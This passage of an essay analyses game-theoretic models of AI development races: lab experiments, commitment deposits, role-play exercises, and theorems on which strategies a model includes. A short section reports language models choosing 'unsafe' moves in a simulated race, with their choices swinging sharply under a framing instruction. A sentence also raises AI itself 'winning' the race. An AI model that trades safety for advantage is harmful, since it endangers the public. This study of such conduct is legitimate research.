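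Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. It chose unsafe 33% of the time on average, which implies that it almost always chose safe at 60% too. At each level of risk, these choices are the most profitable in the table if both players follow the same plan. But Claude was playing against a copy of itself, which is likely to reason as it does, so we can't infer from its restraint how it would treat a reckless competitor.

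A short instruction could greatly change the models' behaviour. Pham and colleagues added a description of the company's executive, with six levels from very cautious to very willing to take risks. In the models they tested this way, the rate of unsafe choices was between 50 and 98 percentage points higher with the most risk-taking executive than with the most cautious one. If a company let an AI system make such decisions, the system's behaviour could depend more on how the company described the job than on the options available.

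Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, using only the two OpenAI models.

| Model | Three companies | Four companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% unsafe | 27% unsafe | 22% unsafe |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% unsafe | 87% unsafe | 84% unsafe |

Neither model became steadily less safe as the number of companies grew. This is only weak evidence against the theories that predict more danger with more competitors, because adding a company also changed the payoffs in each round and lengthened the instructions, and each combination of model, risk level and group size had only ten races. GPT-5.4-nano's rate was much higher here than in the two-player game, but Pham and colleagues had no two-player race with matching payoffs for comparison.

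It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoffs only 17% of the time. Its rate of unsafe choices ranged from zero to about a third depending on the story used to present the same game. The seven models may understand the game better, but sensible-looking choices are not enough to show that they do.

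Pham and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory and limited to the models, prompts and settings they tested. Five of the seven models are small, inexpensive versions, so more capable systems might behave differently. The labels "safe" and "unsafe" refer only to moves in this game, so a model with a low score is not necessarily safe in general.

### Adding a way to commit

To find out whether an extra option changes behaviour, experimenters have to compare groups that have it with groups that don't. Economists have done this with voluntary agreements to pay for public goods. A public good, such as a stable climate, benefits everyone in a group whoever pays for it, so each member would prefer to let the others pay, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

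Cherry and McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, studied agreements backed by a deposit. Players in their laboratory experiment first decided whether to join and pay the deposit. If enough of them joined, the agreement took effect and the members chose how much to contribute. Members who did what they promised got their deposits back. Those who didn't lost their deposits, so nobody had to collect a fine from them.

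Suppose an agreement in the two-by-two race takes effect only if both developers sign and each deposits 1.5, which it loses if it races. A developer that races against a restrained rival then gets 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, less than the 3 it gets by keeping its promise. If the rival races, racing gives it −0.5 and restraint gives it 0, so restraint is better in both cases. A deposit of 0.5 would be too small, because racing against a restrained rival would still give 3.5. Theory predicts that both developers would then race and lose their deposits, so neither should sign.

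People did better than this in *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2017), where agreements with deposits could raise contributions even when players were unsure how much the public good would benefit them. Deposits too small to deter cheating also helped. Cherry and McEvoy suggest that paying a deposit helps players coordinate. A player who sees others pay may expect them to cooperate, and may prefer to cooperate with people who do. The payoffs in the two-by-two race don't include that preference.

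The terms of a commitment also affect how much people contribute. McEvoy (2008) found that groups provided less of a public good when members could break their commitments and had to pay for enforcement themselves. These agreements needed more members to be stable, and many who joined then cheated. Groups provided significantly more when an agreement required everyone to join, as the windfall clause in Bova and colleagues' model does.

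These experiments give some reason to think that a voluntary agreement between AI developers could work better than a model of purely selfish players predicts. But a player who contributes too little to a public good usually makes everyone slightly worse off, while a developer that cheats in a race may take the whole prize. In Fernández Domingos and Han's game, a single unsafe choice against a safe rival raises expected earnings by 40 to 50 units, so removing the temptation at every level of risk would take a deposit of around half the prize. Developers that expect AI to be worth trillions of dollars could not easily deposit half of that.

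Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding commitments, monitoring, liability or a coordinated slowdown to their game. This would test these options better than borrowing results from public goods games, because players would face the same temptation to win with and without the new option.

### When players can invent their own moves

A laboratory game can include only the options its designers thought of. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, describe a more open exercise, an early version of a game called Intelligence Rising. They ran it at more than 30 events, each with 3 to 70 participants. Facilitators later ran 43 games over four years.

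In the most open version, players choose roles such as a president, a general or the head of a technology company, and may attempt anything. A game lasts four to eight turns, each representing one or two years. In each turn, players negotiate, take private actions and then public ones. A facilitator decides what happens, sometimes using random numbers.

Players used most of the options that simple race models leave out.

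| Type of move | What players tried |
|---|---|
| Agreements | Deals between countries, deals across the industry, joint work on AI safety |
| Joining forces | Acquisitions, and alliances between companies and governments |
| Sharing | Deals on data, money, staff and hardware |
| Government action | Regulating AI, taxing technology companies or breaking them up |
| Secrecy and attack | Hidden research, espionage, interfering with rivals' computer systems and hardware |
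| Influence | Lobbying governments, luring away staff, interfering in public debate |

Avin and colleagues do not include pauses in their lists of moves and topics, though they say that the list of topics is incomplete. They also report that in almost all games, players kept developing more advanced AI with all the resources they could spare, despite the many moves available to them. Players did this even when they could not tell what the next advance would be worth, and even after earlier advances had caused instability.

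The design of the game may explain some of this. In a more structured version, eight players represent the American and Chinese governments and the companies Alphabet and Tencent. Players assign each organisation's limited supply of AI researchers to new technologies or products, then roll dice to see whether they succeed. A chart shows which technologies each advance will unlock. Players who are given researchers and a chart of discoveries will naturally try to make those discoveries, even if the rules allow other choices.

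Choosing well also became harder as new technologies gave players more options. Some players picked at random or quickly settled for something good enough, while others aimed for one distant technology. An equilibrium calculation assumes that players compare every available strategy, so a model with a very long list of options may describe behaviour less realistically.

The games ended in many different ways. One ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17%, and several sources said that somebody had built AGI. Their confidence in its safety ranged from 25% to 75%. Avin and colleagues do not count how many games ended well, but they found that a good outcome often required all players to cooperate on safety and restrict some destabilising uses of AI.

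Cooperation was easier when it began early or when players recognised a common threat, such as a serious accident or a dangerous system nearing completion. Players could then sometimes forgive earlier spying and sabotage. After a warning shot, the countries in Tan's model could only lead or follow, but frightened players in the role-play could negotiate new rules.

These games are good for discovering moves that a model has missed, but they cannot show how often real developers would use those moves. Avin and colleagues encourage players to include some unlikely actions to explore surprising futures. The facilitator's beliefs also determine whether an attack works or a treaty holds. Avin and colleagues support the method by citing research in which people who acted out the two sides of a conflict predicted the real decisions much better than people who only tried to imagine them. That research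 concerned conflicts whose outcomes were known, so it is weaker evidence that role-play can predict a race to a technology that nobody has built.

Some exercises give players a starting list without confining them to it. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that RAND researchers have run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders and others. In one series, participants play senior American officials who advise the president during an AI crisis. They discuss courses of action that their staff present and then recommend one. This resembles how governments often make decisions, but it gives whoever writes the staff's list considerable influence over the result. The exercise also begins after the crisis has arrived, so it can show how officials might respond to a race but not whether they would have started one.

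## Can a list of options be shown to be complete?

Players in the role-play games thought of moves that most race models leave out, and a modeller who added all of those moves could still miss others. The rules of chess and poker specify what each player can do. In *What's wrong with game theory*, the economist John Quiggin (posting as John Q, 2005) points out that most economic interactions have no such rules, so the modeller has to supply the strategies as part of the model.

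Nobody can prove that a list of options is complete, because developers might think of another move. But a modeller can sometimes prove that a longer list would not change a particular conclusion.

### Widening a range of choices

*More strategies, more Nash equilibria* (Bade, Haeringer and Renou, 2007) covers two-player games in which each player chooses a number from an interval, such as a safety level between 0 and 1. It shows that, under two conditions, widening the intervals never reduces the number of pure equilibria, meaning those in which nobody randomises. The first condition is that payoffs have no sudden jumps. The second is that, whatever the other player does, each player's payoff rises up to a single best choice and falls after it.

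In the proof, a player with a narrower interval makes the same choice as with a wider one if that choice is still allowed, and otherwise picks the nearest endpoint. An equilibrium that exists only in the narrower game must therefore have at least one player at an endpoint who would prefer to go past it. Because best replies change continuously, the wider game must have an equilibrium somewhere beyond that endpoint. Bade and colleagues show that no two equilibria of the narrower game lead to the same equilibrium of the wider one.

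The contest with luck that Emery-Xu and colleagues studied meets these conditions when information is public. In the earlier example with a disaster cost of 2, if the states can choose any safety level, the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0.6. The theorem implies that a law requiring a level of at least 0.7 would also leave exactly one equilibrium, in which both choose 0.7. But if the states can choose only 0.85 or 1, as in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both equilibria. The theorem does not apply to this case because two separate points are not an interval.

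The theorem also doesn't cover new kinds of action. A wider interval lets a developer go faster or slower than before, but it doesn't add options such as merging or attacking. Bade and colleagues show that their result can fail if one player chooses two quantities at once, or if there are three players. In their three-player example, capping one player's choice at half its former maximum gives the other two an extra equilibrium.

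The result can also fail when players choose from a short list of separate actions, as they do in the two-by-two race. In another of the paper's examples, a game with two players and two actions per player has two equilibria. Each player gets 1 in the first and 3 in the second. Both players are then offered a third action that gives them 4 whatever the other player does. Both choose it, and the two original equilibria disappear.

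The number of equilibria is also a poor measure of danger. In the secret-race example, adding the secret option raises the number of pure equilibria from two to four and removes the only safe one.

### When a modeller can add anything

In *Can game theory be saved?*, Menezes and Quiggin (2007) consider what happens when nothing restricts the strategies a modeller may add to a game. They rely on their earlier theorem that a modeller can make any outcome a Nash equilibrium by adding strategies, provided the outcome gives each player at least what it could secure alone.

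The strategy "match" does this for mutual restraint in the two-by-two race. A modeller can support other outcomes the same way, by giving each developer a strategy that does its part if the rival has chosen the corresponding strategy, and races otherwise. An outcome that gives a developer less than 1 remains impossible, because that developer could do better by racing.

The commitment folk theorem reaches a similarly wide range of outcomes to Menezes and Quiggin's theorem, but it uses one set of devices for all of them. In Menezes and Quiggin's theorem, the modeller can pick the outcome first and then invent the strategies that support it, so the theorem gives no reason to think that real developers have those strategies.

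The prediction can change even if the modeller only describes the same behaviour differently, without adding a new kind. Menezes and Quiggin study contests such as elections in *Outcomes and Strategy Choices in Tullock Contests* (2005) and in their 2007 paper. Suppose two candidates compete for an office worth 1, and each candidate's chance of winning equals their share of total spending. They spend the money on influence, which gets more expensive as they buy more. The table combines results from the two papers.

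| What each candidate chooses, taking the rival's choice as fixed | Spending by each candidate |
|---|---|
| How much influence to buy | 1/6 |
| How much money to spend | 1/4 |
| A valuation that sets its payment for any given chance of winning | 1/3 |
| What price to offer for influence | 1/2 |

In the last case, the candidates together spend as much as the office is worth. The results differ because a candidate's best choice depends on how they expect the rival to react. A candidate who thinks the rival's budget is fixed expects the rival not to spend more in response. One who thinks the rival's price is fixed expects to win all the influence by offering slightly more.

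In another version, one candidate moves first and commits to spending a fixed multiple of what the other spends. If that multiple is 19, the first candidate has a 95% chance of winning any contest. A rival that must spend at least 0.1 to run then stays out, and the first candidate wins while spending almost nothing.

A model in which each AI lab takes its rivals' computing budgets as fixed could predict a different race from one in which each lab expects its rivals to match any increase.

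A list of options can be too short or too long. The two-by-two race, with only "race" and "restrain", has a single equilibrium and leaves out "match", which could give both developers a way out. If the modeller adds every conceivable strategy, the model rules out only outcomes in which a developer's payoff is less than 1.

Menezes and Quiggin would narrow the list of options with evidence from outside the model, such as laws, social norms and observations of how the players make decisions. They doubt that adding a first stage in which the players choose the list would help, because their theorem applies to two-stage games too. A reader of Quiggin's post suggested that governments can use game theory to write the rules themselves, as they do when they design auctions, but added that players then look for ways around those rules.

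### Four reasons to leave an option out

A modeller can defend a short list by arguing that an omitted option is infeasible in the time available, that it is dominated, that the payoffs already include its effects, or that the conclusion rests on a guarantee that holds even if the rival gains new options. Each argument works only for some omissions.

A model of an AI race can leave out forms of monitoring that would take too long to develop. If the race will probably end within a year, the model can omit agreements that depend on the tamper-proof monitoring processor that Scher and Thiergart describe, which could take up to two years to design and test. But it should still include monitoring by inspectors, who could start counting chips as soon as governments let them in.

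This argument can also be circular, because it can exclude two options that could make each other possible. Suppose a modeller leaves out a long pause because nobody could verify it, and leaves out the processor because the race will end before engineers can build it. An 18-month pause, about as long as the agreement lasts in Gan's main example, would give the engineers much of the time they need.

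No player uses a strictly dominated action in an equilibrium of a one-shot game, because another action always gives a higher payoff, so removing the dominated action doesn't change the equilibria. Sabotage is strictly dominated in the first section's example, so the modeller can safely leave it out if both developers choose once, at the same time. But if B can visibly commit to the threat of sabotage in that example, A will restrain.

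An action that is never worth taking by itself can therefore still be useful in a plan. Restraint is strictly dominated in the two-by-two race, so a modeller who removed every dominated action would remove restraint, which match and the grim trigger both require. To use this defence properly, the modeller has to compare complete plans, including binding ones if the players can make them.

A modeller can put an option's effects into the payoffs when the players have no real decision to make about it. A fixed fine for racing is easy to include this way, but a merger is harder. Armstrong and colleagues represent a merger by lowering the number of teams, which assumes that two teams have agreed to merge. But a merger can make a race safer even when no two teams would choose it, as in the earlier race between four teams, so the model has to include merging as a choice.

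The argument from a guarantee is more powerful because it can cover moves the modeller has never thought of. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, a firm that starts level with its rival on the safety threshold can secure the value of joint racing by going at full speed. In their main example, with a constant hazard of 0.4, joint racing is worth 0.417, while permanent pacing is worth 0.4. As long as the rival can affect the firm only through the rival's own speed, no promise, threat or conditional plan will make permanent pacing an equilibrium, whether or not the modeller has listed it.

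Sabotage could remove this guarantee. Suppose a rival's attacks could permanently end the racing firm's profits, at a hazard rate of κ. Racing then secures only 1/(2.4 + κ), which is less than 0.4 once κ is above 0.1. If firms discount future profits at 10% a year, that threshold is about a 0.3% chance a year. The threshold is higher when racing is safer. With a hazard of 0.1, attacks would need about a 1.3% chance of success a year to make racing worth less than pacing.

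A new option could also make pacing more valuable. If the firms could share safety research and so raise the threshold's speed from 0.5 to more than 0.6, permanent pacing would be worth more than racing at a hazard of 0.4. The racing firm's own new options cannot weaken its guarantee, because it can ignore them. A modeller who relies on the guarantee therefore has to look only for moves that let somebody harm a racing firm, including government fines, and moves that make restraint more valuable, which is a much shorter search than one for every possible move.

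### Small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage faced the problem of incomplete lists when he laid the foundations of Bayesian decision theory. In this theory, people attach probabilities to everything that might happen and choose the act with the best expected result. Savage restricted the theory to what he called small worlds. According to *Making decisions in large worlds*, his book *Foundations of Statistics* explained the restriction with two proverbs. People can always look before they leap in a small world, but in a large world they can cross some bridges only when they come to them.

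Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, recalls that Savage thought it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use his decision theory outside small worlds. The theory requires only that a person's decisions be consistent. Savage expected people to start with snap judgements, work out what they would believe after each possible discovery, and revise any judgements that clashed. This works only if they can examine every possible discovery in advance. Someone who later learns something they had not considered, as in Binmore's example of the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, may have good reason to rethink the whole problem.

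*Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* compares two manufacturers. One makes cans and is able to prove that no other design uses less tin. The other makes aircraft flight control systems, which have to work in conditions too complex and uncertain for anyone to prove that a design is the best.

Binmore accepts Bayesian methods in game theory because a game is a small world almost by definition. The calculations inside a race model can therefore be sound, but treating a real race as that game is doubtful. He compares the mistake to using flat geometry on a round earth. The angles of a small triangle on the ground add up to almost 180 degrees, but those of a triangle covering much of the globe add up to far more. Similarly, a two-choice model might be accurate for a board deciding whether to approve or delay one release this week, but badly wrong for ten years of competition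 between countries.

### Moves that a player has not thought of

Developers themselves may not know all of their rivals' options. The economist G. L. S. Shackle complained in 1972 that game theory leaves no room for surprise, because it assumes the players know everything that can happen. *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (Schipper, 2021) answers him with a theory in which players discover new actions as they play.

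In Schipper's first example, an employer can do a job herself or delegate it to a worker. She knows of two actions the worker might take, and she would rather delegate in either case. The worker also has a third action, which is worth 10 to him and nothing to her. She delegates, and he takes the third action. Both have acted rationally given what they knew, and the result would be an equilibrium under earlier theories. Schipper doesn't count it as one because it cannot last. The employer now knows about the third action, so next time she will do the job herself.

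Schipper calls a game self-confirming if rational play reveals no new actions to anyone. Players never forget a discovery, and the number of possible actions is finite, so repeated play eventually leads to a self-confirming game. The players may still see that game differently, because they don't discover actions that nobody uses.

In the secret-race example, suppose A has never considered secret racing and expects B to restrain. A restrains, expecting a payoff of 3, but gets 0. If the race is repeated, A knows about the secret option and will stop restraining. But if B's secret advance is decisive, A will have no second chance. Schipper's theorem assumes that the players keep playing, so it gives little reassurance about a race that happens only once.

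The theory also gives modellers no way to check that their own list of options is complete, because Schipper has to write down the worker's third action before he can show the employer discovering it. Players may also not know the payoff from a newly discovered action. Schipper notes that when Röntgen discovered X-rays, he did not immediately realise that radiation could do harm, but the theory assumes that players learn their own payoffs by the end of each game. Developers that discover a new way to train or use AI may have to wait much longer to find out how it has harmed them.

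### Leaving the game

Katja Grace, a researcher who surveys AI experts, argued in TIME in 2023 that rushing in an AI race can be a losing move even for the side that finishes first, because the winner may be the AI itself. This makes it different from a classic arms race, which one side could in theory win by getting ahead.

Grace compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice, with riches for everyone on the far shore. One person considers sprinting because she would do it more carefully than Bob, who might sprint anyway. As made-up numbers, suppose that reaching the shore is worth 10, and that the chance of breaking the ice is 20% if she sprints and 30% if Bob does.

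| Her choice | If Bob walks | If Bob sprints |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 10 | 7 |
| Sprint | 8 | 5.6 |

Walking is better for her whatever Bob does. Her greater care would justify sprinting only if her sprint stopped Bob from sprinting, because she would then get 8 instead of 7. Similarly, an AI developer's greater care would justify racing only if finishing first would prevent a less careful rival from building a dangerous system later. Otherwise, the developer's haste only adds to the danger.

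This part of Grace's argument is about payoffs and doesn't depend on adding options. She also argues that if the incentives really are those of an arms race, "the winning move, where possible, is to leave the game". The players can talk, make commitments and check that others keep them, and ask governments for regulations and agreements. In a model, each of these is an extra move, so leaving the two-by-two race means playing a larger game that includes these moves.

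Two developers can leave the two-by-two race together by choosing match, but if only one closes its AI division, its rival can carry on. Grace's argument gives developers a good reason to look for a larger game, though they still have to find out whether their rivals would join them.

Grace also distinguishes the players' payoffs from everyone else's. Whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most people but a great deal to the companies' researchers and investors. A government or a voter can therefore have good reason to change the game even when every developer is content to race.

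### What a simple model is for

A modeller may keep the list short on purpose, to isolate one mechanism. The racing-to-the-precipice model shows that teams can give up safety even if all of them would be better off taking full care and none is malicious or misinformed about the rules. If the model also included spying, mergers and treaties, it would be harder to tell which of them caused the danger. Binmore similarly thinks Savage's theory is as good a modelling tool as any available, though he rejects the claim that it is the only rational way to make decisions.

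A reader of Quiggin's post compared game theory to double-entry bookkeeping, because doing it properly requires making the conclusions consistent with the assumptions. The same reader warned that theorists often find a model that roughly fits some event and wrongly believe they have proved something about it.

Menezes and Quiggin take this danger more seriously. They quote the journalist Michael Mandel, who wrote that if the Cuban Missile Crisis had ended in nuclear war, game theorists could have explained the war as equally rational. The economist Tyler Cowen replied that the world may be close to indeterminate, in which case a theory with many possible outcomes describes it accurately. Menezes and Quiggin answer that if game theory cannot predict anything, it is unclear why anyone should prefer its stories to other stories.

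A simple model can answer this objection if its author fixes the list of options before predicting how people will respond to a change. Fernández Domingos and Han did this in their laboratory race, and the players proved one of the main predictions wrong. A modeller who could have added a strategy after seeing the data would have learned less.

Simple models are less reliable for deciding which options matter, because two options may work only in combination. In the two-by-two race, neither repeating the game nor seeing the rival's choices prevents racing alone, but with both, developers can sustain restraint through a grim trigger. A modeller who tested the two options separately would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.
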